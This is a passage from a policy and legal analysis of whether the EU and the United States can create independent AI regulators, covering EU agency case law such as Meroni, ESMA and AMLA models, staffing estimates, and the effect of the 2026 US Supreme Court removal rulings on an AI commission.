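The two recommendations are easier to reconcile than they look. Novelli and colleagues expect that an agency might drift away from the Commission's wishes, and one of their remedies is for the Commission to keep a unit that duplicates some of the agency's work. This arrangement is roughly the hybrid they started with. Whether it is a good idea depends on the agency's purpose. If the aim is to protect investigations from interference by a commissioner, a unit meant to keep the agency in line with the Commission could undo part of the benefit.

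They want an agency like the European Food Safety Authority or the European Medicines Agency, which is an odder choice because neither has the powers they describe. The food authority gives scientific opinions. The medicines agency assesses new drugs, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise them. If an AI agency worked this way, its scientists could test a model and recommend withdrawing it from the market, but the commissioners would decide whether to withdraw it. Political interference would still be possible, but it would be more visible because the commissioners would have to overrule a published scientific opinion.

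Novelli and colleagues also considered making the AI Office a service shared by all the EU institutions, like CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity response team. This would have moved it out of the Commission without creating an agency. They decided against it because such services support other institutions, for example with recruitment or training, whereas the AI Office has to supervise companies.

### The case for an agency since the AI Act

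Georgios Pavlidis, a law professor in Cyprus, has argued for an EU agency both before and after the Act. In *Guardians of the Digital Frontier*, which discussed the draft law, Pavlidis (2024) modelled the agency on banking supervision. Since 2014 the European Central Bank has directly supervised the most important banks in the eurozone, while national authorities supervise most of the others. He wanted an AI agency to supervise high-risk entities directly, with powers over standards, monitoring and enforcement. It would also support national supervisors and push them towards the same methods.

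His main argument is that AI is used across borders but supervised country by country. Even if every country has the same rules, some will enforce them well and others badly, and companies can settle where enforcement is weakest. He expects governments to worry about sovereignty and businesses about red tape, and he answers that the agency should share the work with national authorities, respond quickly to change and be open about what it does.

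The final Act already deals with much of this for the most capable models, because the Commission enforces the rules for them across the EU. The argument still applies to the AI products that national authorities supervise, such as software for hiring or medical diagnosis. But moving the supervision of advanced models to an agency needs a different justification, and the most obvious one is independence from the Commission.

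Pavlidis took up the question in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency* in December 2025, when the AI Office was almost two years old. He argues that a stronger agency could make policy more coherent, improve the EU's ability to assess risks and help it cooperate with other countries. It would also serve the EU's aim of "digital and technological sovereignty" (roughly, depending less on foreign technology).

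The need for better risk assessment is a good reason to hire more experts, but the Commission could hire them itself. Pursuing sovereignty could make an agency less independent. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and Bruegel warns that wanting to depend less on foreign technology could tempt an enforcer to punish foreign companies unfairly. A regulator whose official purposes included technological sovereignty would find it hard to convince an American company that a large fine was only about safety.

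Ministers from 13 EU countries discussed a single EU digital regulator, which would be broader than an AI agency, at a meeting in October 2025, according to Bruegel. It could take over both AI and online platforms, which would make sense for a chatbot built into a social network. But AI would compete with other subjects for staff and attention, as it does now in the Commission's digital department.

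In March 2026, Bruegel proposed an agency to enforce the Digital Services Act. It advises against an AI agency for now, but the proposed division of labour between the Commission and the agency would be easy to copy for AI. The Commission could keep the power to designate which platforms the strictest rules cover and would make the final decision on broad principles. The agency would set the technical standards for audits, investigate companies, decide whether they had broken the law and impose fines.

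If AI were regulated this way, the Commission would set the computing threshold and designate individual models, while the agency would test the models and deal with their developers. A commissioner could no longer stop an investigation, but could still raise the threshold or decline to designate a smaller model that the agency was worried about. Requiring the Commission to publish its reasons whenever it rejected a recommendation from the agency could help limit this power.

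### ESMA and AMLA as working models

ESMA and AMLA show how an EU agency with real powers over companies can work. They differ in who decides on a fine.

ESMA's decisions are made by its Board of Supervisors, on which the heads of the national securities regulators vote. When ESMA suspects that a credit rating agency has broken the rules, it appoints an independent investigating officer from its staff who has not been involved in supervising the company. The officer collects the evidence and sends the file to the Board, which decides on the fine. This keeps the investigation separate from the decision, though the people who decide are all national regulators.

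AMLA has a General Board for the national authorities too, but Bruegel explains that a smaller Executive Board has the main say on breaches and fines. It consists of AMLA's chair and five independent, full-time members. This arrangement looks better for AI. A board of national regulators would include one from France, the home of the developer Mistral, and one from Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. They might vote fairly, but their governments would have an interest in the result. With an Executive Board like AMLA's, six full-time officials would decide on the fine for Halden, the imaginary developer, instead of 27 commissioners with other departments to run.

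The chairs of both agencies have strong protection. ESMA's chair serves for five years and can have one further term. Since a 2019 reform, the Board of Supervisors has drawn up a shortlist and the Council has appointed the chair after the Parliament confirms the candidate. Bruegel writes that the Board appoints the chair with the Parliament's approval, which is close to the original rule. The Commission, the Parliament and the Council all take part in choosing AMLA's chair, and only the Council can remove her.

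Bruegel gives the same grounds for removal at both agencies: serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the conditions for the job, for example because of permanent incapacity. These grounds are much narrower than those in the EU's standard template for agencies, which also allows dismissal for "unsatisfactory performance". Under AMLA's rules, the chair of an AI agency could infuriate most European governments with a decision and still keep the job, at least until the end of the term. But the hope of a second term could make a chair cautious, so a single, longer term would be safer.

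#### Fees from the companies

Both agencies charge companies fees in proportion to the likely cost of supervising them, so taxpayers do not have to pay the whole cost of supervising rich companies. AMLA's fees depend on a company's size and risk.

The AI Act has no such fee for developers of general-purpose models, so legislators would have to create one. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges the largest platforms according to their number of users in the EU, up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide annual net income. The same cap would work badly for AI, because a developer that spent all its revenue on computing power would have no net income and so would pay nothing, however dangerous its models were. A fee based on size and risk, like AMLA's, would avoid this problem. It could depend on turnover and on how many systemic-risk models the company offers.

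### How many staff would it need?

AMLA's size gives a rough idea of how many staff an AI agency would need. Bruegel expects AMLA to employ slightly more than 400 people, or about ten for each of the 40 financial groups it will supervise, with half of the staff supervising those groups directly. Using AMLA as a reference, Bruegel estimates that an agency for the 21 largest online platforms and search engines would need 200 to 250 people.

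The same calculation for AI requires a guess at how many companies provide models with systemic risk in the EU. Fifteen is a reasonable assumption, and thirty is a fairly high guess. The Commission sent its first formal requests to more than 30 developers in August 2026, but some of the questions were about copyright and transparency, which also concern developers of less capable models.

| Assumed number of providers | Direct supervisors | Total staff |
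|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 15 | 75 | 150 |
| 30 | 150 | 300 |

With 15 providers, the agency would need about 150 people, including 75 direct supervisors. That total is close to the 160 people that the think tank Pour Demain recommended. In July 2026, the AI Office unit that oversees the most capable models had 36 people, about half the estimated 75 supervisors needed.

These figures could easily be wrong, because AMLA's ratio is still a plan. According to A-Team Insight, a publisher on financial technology, AMLA must start selecting its first groups by July 2027, and direct supervision starts six months after it publishes the list. It will supervise up to 40 groups at first and can add more as its resources grow. AMLA can therefore match the number of groups to its staff, but an AI agency could not, because it would be responsible for every model that met the legal test.

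An AI agency's work would also differ from AMLA's. AMLA will supervise groups that operate in at least six EU countries, with separate customers and records to check in each, and staff from national authorities will join its supervisory teams. An AI developer may have only a few important models, which are the same in every country, so five supervisors per company could be too many. But few national authorities have people who can test an advanced model, so an AI agency could not borrow many staff.

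Some of the work does not depend on how many companies the agency supervises. A good test of whether a model can break into computer networks takes as much effort to create for five developers as for fifty, and someone has to keep improving it as the models get better. The agency would also need lawyers, a personnel department and secure computers even if it supervised only one company, so a small agency would probably need more than ten people per developer.

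The estimate of 150 people also covers only the work on models. Since July 2026 the AI Office has had the powers of a market surveillance authority over certain AI systems too, according to the European Parliament's summary. An agency that took over this work would need more people.

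## Does EU law allow an agency to make binding decisions about AI models?

EU law probably allows an agency to make most of the binding decisions needed to supervise AI models. But for decisions that depend on how much risk society should accept, the agency would need either the Commission's approval or much more precise rules than the AI Act now contains.

The doubt arises because the EU Treaties divide power among named institutions, such as the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the European Central Bank, and agencies are not among them. Some Treaty articles mention agencies, such as the one that lets the EU's courts review their acts. But no article explains in general when legislators can create an agency or what powers they can give it, so the Court of Justice has addressed these questions case by case. Legislators need a Treaty article that lets them set up the agency, and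 they must respect the Meroni doctrine, the case law on how much discretion such a body can have.

### Scrap metal, pensions and the early limits

The Meroni doctrine comes from a 1958 dispute about scrap metal. Six European countries then had a common market in coal and steel, run by an executive called the High Authority. To keep scrap affordable, companies that used it had to pay into a fund that evened out the prices of imported and local scrap. The High Authority had two private-law bodies in Brussels run the scheme. Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, describes how two Italian sister companies named Meroni failed to pay and challenged the High Authority's payment orders, partly because nobody had properly explained how the Brussels bodies calculated the sums.

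The Court annulled the orders because the High Authority had not required the Brussels bodies to give reasons and publish data, as it would have had to do if it had run the scheme itself. The judges also laid down a general rule, which went further than the companies had asked. An institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" that a court can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy, because that would bring about "an actual transfer of responsibility". They reasoned that the balance of powers among the institutions protects the companies subject to their rules, and that this protection would mean little if outside bodies could exercise such discretion.

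The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had taken a more permissive view. According to Patrin, he accepted delegation as long as companies kept their full legal protection. An AI agency would have few problems under this approach, since companies could challenge its decisions in court.

*Romano* (1981) seemed to limit agencies' powers even further. A pensioner with entitlements in Italy and Belgium disputed an exchange rate based on a decision by a committee of national officials. The Court held that the Council could not empower such a committee to adopt "acts having the force of law". Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, takes this to mean that agencies could adopt only non-binding decisions. If that were still the law, the EU could have the advisory AI agency that SHERPA proposed, but not one that could fine a developer.

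### Which Treaty article could create the agency?

The Court took up this question in 2006. Most EU laws on products and markets rest on what is now Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures that harmonise national laws for the internal market. Legislators had used the article's predecessor to create ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which then mainly gave advice. Britain objected that setting up an advisory body did not harmonise national laws.

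The Court ruled against Britain, holding that legislators may decide that harmonisation needs the support of a specialised body, provided the body's tasks are closely linked to the harmonising laws.

An agency that enforced the AI Act's rules on models would easily pass this test. The Act is based mainly on Article 114, which the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) also cites. The link would weaken if legislators gave the agency other work, such as funding European AI companies. They might then need a different article, and the usual fallback, Article 352, requires unanimity in the Council, so any one government could block the agency.

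ENISA had no power over companies, so the 2006 ruling did not settle whether Article 114 could support an agency that did.

### The short-selling judgment

A few years later, Britain went to court again over a 2012 regulation that let ESMA ban or restrict short selling in an emergency. Short selling usually means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. ESMA could bind traders directly, even where a national regulator had chosen to do nothing. Britain argued that this breached Meroni and Romano and that Article 114 was the wrong legal basis.

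In January 2014 the Court rejected every argument. On Meroni, it pointed to the regulation's conditions. ESMA could act only if a threat to the orderly functioning of markets or the stability of the financial system had cross-border implications and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA had to consult other bodies first, and its measures lapsed unless it renewed them at least every three months. As Simoncini explains, the Court accepted that an agency can have some "margin of discretion" if objective criteria guide that discretion, courts can review the agency's decisions, and the task requires a "high degree of professional expertise".

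The Court dealt with Romano briefly, reasoning that agencies must be able to adopt acts of general application because the present Treaties let people challenge such acts. Simoncini finds this part of the reasoning underdeveloped, but it removed the main obstacle to binding decisions by agencies.

The Court also held that legislators can use Article 114 to give an agency powers over private companies, especially where decisions require expertise and speed. The Advocate General had advised that the proper basis was Article 352 instead. If the Court had agreed with him, creating an AI agency with such powers would now require the consent of all 27 EU governments.

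### Two failing banks

The next cases were less favourable to independent agencies. In June 2017 the European Central Bank declared that Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, was failing or likely to fail. The following day the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, adopted a scheme that sold the bank to Banco Santander for one euro. The Commission endorsed the scheme the same day, and shareholders and creditors sued.

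The General Court, the lower EU court, tried to satisfy Meroni by treating the SRB's part as technical and the Commission's part as discretionary, and it let the investors challenge the SRB's scheme directly. In June 2024 the Court of Justice overruled it. It held that the discretionary aspects of a rescue were "inextricably linked" to the technical ones. The scheme had binding effect only because the Commission had endorsed it, so investors had to challenge the Commission's decision. The endorsement also kept the scheme within Meroni, because it left a Treaty institution to make the final assessment of how to balance financial stability, the internal market, national budgets and the interests of shareholders and creditors.

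ESMA could therefore ban short selling on its own, while the SRB could not rescue a bank without the Commission. Simoncini suggests that which model should apply depends on how much discretion the decision involves.

A ruling in December 2025 helped to answer her. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest December 2025* (2026), the case concerned ABLV, a Latvian bank that could no longer make payments in dollars after the US Treasury proposed to label it a money-laundering concern. Ten days after the proposal, the European Central Bank declared the bank failing or likely to fail, and the SRB decided that a rescue was not in the public interest. ABLV argued that, after the Banco Popular judgment, the SRB could not decide this alone.

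The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, giving two main reasons in its full ruling, *Sentenza della Corte (Grande Sezione)* (2025). First, to refuse a rescue, the SRB only has to check whether the conditions in the law are met. It does not have to choose rescue tools, which is the step that requires balancing interests. Second, a refusal ends the procedure without imposing measures or committing money. The judges added that their earlier remark that the SRB lacks the power to adopt acts with independent legal effects applied only to rescue schemes. The SRB welcomed the confirmation that it could take such decisions "without further endorsement by other European institutions".

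Among other conditions, the SRB checks whether a rescue is necessary in the public interest. This requires judgement, but the Court accepted it because the law sets out what to consider. An AI agency could rely on this ruling when it applies a vague concept that the law has broken down into criteria. It could not rely on the ruling too heavily, though, because a fine or a withdrawal order imposes an obligation on a company, while a refusal to rescue a bank does not.

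### Five questions for any new power

The Court has not published a checklist, but the cases suggest these questions:

1. Does the law define the power precisely?
2. Do objective criteria limit the agency's discretion?
3. Does the decision need technical expertise?
4. Can a court check the decision against the criteria?
5. Does a Treaty institution keep the policy choice?

Expertise strengthens the case for an agency but cannot make up for missing criteria in the law. To keep the policy choice with the EU institutions, the Parliament and the Council can make it in advance by writing detailed conditions into the law, as they did for short selling, or the Commission can approve each agency decision, as it does for bank rescues. Only the first option lets the agency decide individual cases on its own.

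### The test applied to the AI Act

#### Demanding documents

The EU could give an agency the power to request information from companies with little legal risk. Under the AI Act, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The agency would choose which companies to ask, but every investigator has this kind of discretion, and using it does not involve making policy.

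#### Evaluating a model

An agency could also evaluate models. The Act limits the grounds for an evaluation, and few of the agency's decisions would depend more on expertise. But the agency would have some freedom in choosing the tests, and a harsh enough set could make any model look dangerous. The Act already has the Commission adopt general rules on how evaluations work, so legislators could leave rulemaking to the Commission and let the agency run the tests.

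#### Fining a breach

Letting an agency impose fines is fairly safe under EU law, provided that the breach is clear. Halden, the imaginary developer, left tests out of its risk assessment, and an agency could establish that as a fact. Setting the amount is harder because the Act leaves a very wide range. It sets a maximum, which for Halden is €600 million, and requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

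Bruegel would count fines as technical if well-defined criteria limited the agency's discretion. The law under which ESMA fines credit rating agencies is a model for such criteria. It lists the infringements, gives a range for the basic fine for each one, and sets multipliers for aggravating and mitigating facts. A similar scale for AI would make the agency's fines easier to defend in court, but also easier for companies to budget for.

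#### Designating a model as posing systemic risk

The answer depends on the route. To decide whether a model's training compute exceeds the threshold, the agency mostly has to check a number. If the developer argues that its model is harmless despite its size, the agency needs more judgement, but it would still be assessing a factual claim.

It is more doubtful whether an agency could designate a model below the threshold. The Act lists criteria for this, such as the number of parameters (the internal values that a model learns in training), the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users, but it does not specify how much weight each should have. Bruegel regards designation as one of the Commission's main discretionary powers. The ABLV ruling suggests that an agency could make these decisions, since it would be checking conditions set out in law. Legislators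 could strengthen the agency's legal position by setting minimum scores for the criteria. To avoid legal risk, they could instead have the agency recommend designations and the Commission make the decisions.

The agency could not move the threshold itself, because that would change the law for everyone, and the Treaties let legislators delegate that kind of amendment only to the Commission. The agency could still draft the amendment. ESMA and its sister agencies draft technical standards in finance, and Simoncini notes that the procedure strongly limits the Commission's freedom to depart from their drafts.

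#### Judging whether risk mitigation is adequate

This power raises the most serious problem. The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not define an acceptable level of risk. Under the code of practice, developers propose their own criteria.

Suppose evaluators find that Halden's model makes an amateur hacker somewhat more dangerous. Measuring the added danger is technical work, but whether the public should accept it in return for a model that also helps thousands of companies fix their software is a political choice. Meroni forbids an agency from making this choice without guidance, however good its scientists are.

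Legislators could preserve the agency's power to make binding decisions by having it test models against limits set and published by the Commission or the legislators themselves. One limit might be that a developer may not release a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. Such limits would go out of date quickly and need frequent revision. Until they existed, the agency could, with little legal risk, check whether a developer had run the tests it promised and followed its own safety plan. This would catch careless companies but not those with low standards.

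#### Withdrawing a model from the market

As the Act stands, an agency probably could not order a permanent withdrawal alone. The Act lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and sets no separate conditions for the harshest measures. A withdrawal would also affect every business that had built on the model, and perhaps relations with the developer's home country. Weighing those effects looks a lot like the balancing involved in a bank rescue.

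A ban on short selling can also disrupt a whole market, and ESMA can impose one alone, but its bans are temporary and depend on listed conditions. Legislators could apply both limits to the AI agency. They could let it suspend a model for up to three months if a test or an incident showed a specified danger and no milder measure would work in time. A permanent withdrawal would need the Commission's endorsement.

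The endorsement need not take long. For a bank rescue, the Commission has 24 hours to endorse the SRB's scheme or object to its discretionary aspects. Within the first 12 hours, it can propose that the Council object because the rescue is not in the public interest. An AI case would rarely be so urgent, so the deadline could be longer, but a limit of two weeks would still prevent a commissioner from delaying a decision indefinitely.

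### The price of the Commission's endorsement

Having the Commission endorse the agency's decisions solves the legal problem but brings back the political one. If the Commission can refuse to withdraw a model, a government that wants to protect the developer can lobby it to refuse. Requiring the Commission to publish its reasons for a refusal would help here too.

Endorsement also changes whom a company can sue. In May 2025, in a case brought by the Russian bank Sberbank, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025) again classed an SRB rescue scheme as a preparatory act that is not open to challenge. Halden would likewise have to challenge the Commission's decision, even if it mainly objected to the agency's tests.

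Formal endorsement by the Commission may not be enough. In the Banco Popular litigation, the General Court accepted that the Commission could endorse a resolution scheme largely by referring to the Single Resolution Board's reasons. Simoncini cites the legal scholar Brito Bastos, who objected that nobody could then tell whether the Commission had used its discretion or merely validated the agency's work. She also cites the EU agencies scholar Merijn Chamon, who pointed out that the Court rejected the Brussels scrap scheme in 1958 even though the High Authority had an observer with a veto in the bodies that ran it. The Commission would therefore have to examine the agency's proposals properly, which takes staff and gives politicians an opportunity to influence the decision. It makes sense to require endorsement for permanent withdrawals and perhaps some designations, but not for document requests,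 tests or ordinary fines.

### Product safety or public policy?

Bruegel thinks an AI agency would face less risk under Meroni than an agency for the Digital Markets Act. The powers in that law resemble the competition powers that the Treaty expressly gives the Commission. The AI Act is mainly product regulation, so enforcing it largely means checking whether companies have met its requirements, which takes little discretion. Bruegel extends the argument to general-purpose models, whose developers must keep up-to-date information on how they trained them.

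This argument is convincing for paperwork but much less so for systemic risk. Product law works well when a standard sets a requirement that an inspector can test, such as how much weight a lift cable must hold. The Act has no equivalent standard for a model that might help someone attack a power grid. Its definition of systemic risk is so broad that it covers almost any serious worry about AI. Bruegel itself warns that these risks are not yet well defined in practice and that someone could exploit the vagueness for political ends. It also accepts that judging whether a developer has done enough to reduce them may be partly subjective.

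The case law also supports the sceptics. If technical and discretionary judgements are inseparable in a bank rescue, they may be inseparable in a decision about a dangerous model too. Simoncini argues that complex technical assessments "are not neutral" and can involve value judgements. But she still wants the Court to accept agency discretion where legislators have already set the priorities and made the policy choices.

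That seems the best way to reconcile the two views. Bruegel's reading describes what the AI Act could become if legislators or the Commission defined acceptable risk more precisely. The sceptics' reading is closer to the current text, at least for mitigation and withdrawal. A law that only replaced "the Commission" with "the agency" throughout the current Act would be legally risky.

### What AMLA proves

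The EU's legislators evidently believe they can give an agency strong powers, since they have allowed AMLA to issue binding decisions to the financial groups it will supervise and to fine them. Bruegel takes AMLA's creation as confirmation that delegating significant powers is considered compatible with EU law.

AMLA's powers show what the legislators think EU law allows, but the Court makes the final decision. AMLA has not begun direct supervision, so no court can yet have ruled on a fine against a group it supervises directly. AMLA's task is also easier than an AI regulator's in one respect, because it enforces detailed rules on matters such as checking customers' identities and is not expected to decide how much money laundering is acceptable.

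Banking supervision, which Pavlidis used as a model for an AI agency, is even weaker evidence. The European Central Bank is a Treaty institution, and a Treaty article specifically allows legislators to give it supervisory tasks. There is no such article for an AI agency.

A developer facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros would have good reason to argue that the agency's powers were unlawful, even if the argument was unlikely to succeed. Simoncini expects more strategic litigation of this kind as agencies take on more work. Legislators could limit the effect of a successful challenge by putting each power in its own article, with its own conditions. In the short-selling case, Britain asked the Court to annul only the article on ESMA's emergency powers, so the rest of the regulation would have stayed in force even if Britain had won.

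## Can the United States still create an independent AI regulator?

Congress can probably no longer create an independent AI regulator with binding powers. It can still set up a commission with several members and fixed terms, but since June 2026 it almost certainly cannot stop a president from firing the members. The remaining protections are weaker, and they work best for a body that tests models and publishes the results without giving orders to companies.

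### The commission model

Congress has usually protected a regulator's independence by putting a group in charge of it. It created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to stop unfair business practices, and later used the same design for many other agencies. The FTC has five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They serve staggered seven-year terms, so a new president should inherit most of them and replace them gradually. No more than three may belong to the same party. The original law let the president dismiss them early only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or serious misconduct.

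In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner two years into his term, without giving any of these reasons. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the executor. The Court had held nine years earlier that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, so it had to explain why a commissioner was different. It reasoned that the FTC did not exercise executive power, because the commission worked partly like a legislature, filling in the details of a general law, and partly like a court.

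The explanation was strained, since investigating and charging companies looks like executive work. But Congress relied on it for 90 years, and a five-member AI commission would have been an obvious choice if the law had not changed.

### What the Supreme Court decided

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered her reinstatement. The Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

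Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. A president needs subordinates to help carry out the laws, and Roberts reasoned that voters can hold the president responsible for those subordinates only if the president can fire them. He also relied on a 1789 debate in the First Congress, which he read as settling that the power to fire them comes from the Constitution and that Congress cannot limit it.

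He then said the FTC is executive because it writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them in its own hearings, and sues in federal court. More generally, an agency that carries out a law "against private parties" exercises executive power. This covers almost any AI regulator with binding powers, because fining a developer or ordering it to withdraw a model is action against a private party.

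Roberts also doubted that independence keeps politics out. He argued that when the president loses influence over an agency, Congress tends to gain it. To support this, he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now one of the three dissenting justices.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted commissions like the FTC. Her most useful argument for designing an AI regulator is that the other safeguards depend on removal protection. Without it, a president can defeat a limit on members from one party by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time. The FTC had only two commissioners left by the time of the ruling.

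Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but wrote separately about the consequences. Congress had given these commissions broad powers to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because it thought presidents would not control them, but now presidents would. Gorsuch wants the courts to respond by limiting how much lawmaking power Congress can give any agency. No other justice joined him, but if the Court adopted his view, a law that only told an AI commission to keep advanced models safe would be at risk of being struck down.

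#### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court ruled five to four that the president had to give her notice and a hearing before dismissing her. The Court let her stay in office while the case continued.

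The majority relied on the history of national banks. The first Congress set up a bank that the president did not control, a second bank followed, and the Court regarded the Federal Reserve as their successor. The Congressional Research Service suggests that other agencies may now have to find similar precedents from the founding era, but it is hard to think of one for an AI regulator.

Congress could try to use the exception by giving the Federal Reserve responsibility for AI. Sotomayor asked what would happen if Congress added functions that the early banks never had, and the majority did not answer. But the Court's reasoning was about monetary policy, which an AI division would have nothing to do with.

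Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in the majority in both cases, and they could join the three *Slaughter* dissenters to form a majority for another exception. A lawyer defending an independent AI commission would therefore mainly need to persuade those two, and nothing they have written suggests that this would be easy.

### How a president can steer a commission without firing anyone

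Trump had already tightened control over the independent agencies 16 months before the ruling. His February 2025 executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), gives the White House several ways to influence a commission without firing any of its members.

Suppose an AI commission wanted to make developers test their models for dangerous biological knowledge. It would have to send any significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, before publishing it. The president's budget office could stop the commission from spending money on the tests unless a law required it. If the commission's lawyers thought the rule covered models sold only to businesses and the attorney general disagreed, the attorney general's reading would bind them. The commission would also have a White House liaison on its staff, and its chair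 would have to consult the president's advisers regularly about priorities.

The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy decisions but covers its supervision of banks. An AI regulator's work would be much more like supervising banks than setting monetary policy.

A later president could revoke the order in a day, and Congress could override parts of it by law, for instance by requiring particular spending. Neither step would restore protection against removal, because the Court based its ruling on the Constitution.

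### Three proposals for an American regulator

Cass Sunstein argues in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) that the United States needs an AI regulatory commission immediately, even if it cannot be independent. Sunstein is a Harvard law professor who ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs under President Obama. He published these notes in September, after the ruling, and calls them preliminary.

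Sunstein's commission would have five members, including a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. It could investigate companies, require regular reports from them, make rules and impose fines, subject to court review. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein is undecided about whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

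He sees a good argument for independence, which would reduce political pressure, but thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress can grant it. As a substitute, the president could publicly promise to remove members only for cause. No court could enforce the promise, and it would not bind the next president. It might still help if senators demanded it before voting for the bill, since a president who broke it would be breaking a specific bargain. But a promise alone would be weak protection, since Trump fired Slaughter even though a statute and a 90-year-old precedent both forbade it.

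Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, has called for a body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants. Congress created that commission as an independent agency, but Sotomayor listed it among the agencies that *Slaughter* would probably turn into ordinary parts of the executive branch. A new AI commission could copy its licensing powers, expert staff and multi-member board, but probably not the protection Congress meant its members to have against being removed by the president at will.

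Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. An executive department already answers to the president, so *Slaughter* poses no problem for it. But a president who disliked the ban could appoint a secretary unwilling to enforce it. Such a bill therefore needs prohibitions precise enough for a court to apply even when the department is reluctant to enforce them.

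### What happened in the summer of 2026

While the Court was considering Slaughter's case, the administration began deciding which AI models companies could release.

On 2 June Trump signed the executive order behind the voluntary federal programme, under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the national security agencies still had to build the secret tests and design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified.

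On 12 June, before that framework existed, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. It used export controls, which normally govern what companies can sell or send abroad. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, calls the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic took the models off the market, so Americans lost access too. The models returned on 1 July.

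OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI cooperated but did not want this to become "the long-term default".

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework and chose not to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June, as did the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

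#### The case for taking these decisions away from the White House

Most of the criticism concerns how the government made its decisions. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and says it acts after the fact, but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as continuing a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion.

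Under an independent commission with published criteria, Anthropic would have known the test before it released the models, and the commission would have had to explain its decision. Independence would also have made the decision more credible. If a president is known to dislike a developer, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the government pulled the developer's model out of fear or spite.

Some of these improvements don't require independence, though. Congress could order the Commerce Department to publish its criteria and give reasons. Creating a commission would not cancel the export controls, so unless Congress also changed the export laws, the president could ignore the commission and withdraw a model the same way as before.

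#### The case for leaving them there

A model that can break into well-defended networks is a potential weapon. Deciding whether foreigners may use it affects relations with other countries and may depend on secret intelligence. People who think an elected president should make such decisions can point to Roberts's argument that voters need to know whom to blame and whom to fire. They can even cite a footnote in the dissent, where Sotomayor wrote that her position would not prevent the Court from protecting the president's role in areas such as war and foreign affairs.

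This is a strong argument for letting the president decide in an emergency. It is a much weaker defence of the unpublished framework, because voters cannot hold a president responsible for standards they are not allowed to read. It also does not show that the president's staff should measure what a model can do, because a president could keep the final decision on a dangerous model while someone harder to pressure ran the tests.

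### What Congress can still protect

#### Testing without orders

The Court left room for that kind of tester. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and he distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A laboratory that evaluated models for Congress and published its findings could probably be independent of the president. It could not fine Halden, the imaginary developer, or stop it from releasing a model. It might not be able to demand access to the model either, because forcing a company to hand something over looks like acting against a private party. In that case, Halden would have to cooperate, or a congressional committee would have to use its own power to demand evidence.

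Congress could also protect the scientists inside an executive agency from removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court did not rule on removal protections for "inferior officers", who work under a superior answerable to the president. Earlier cases let Congress limit the removal of such officers if they had narrow duties and made no policy. A chief evaluator who only certified test results would fit these conditions fairly well. But Sotomayor warned that the majority's logic could extend to inferior officers and perhaps ordinary civil servants, so this protection might not last.

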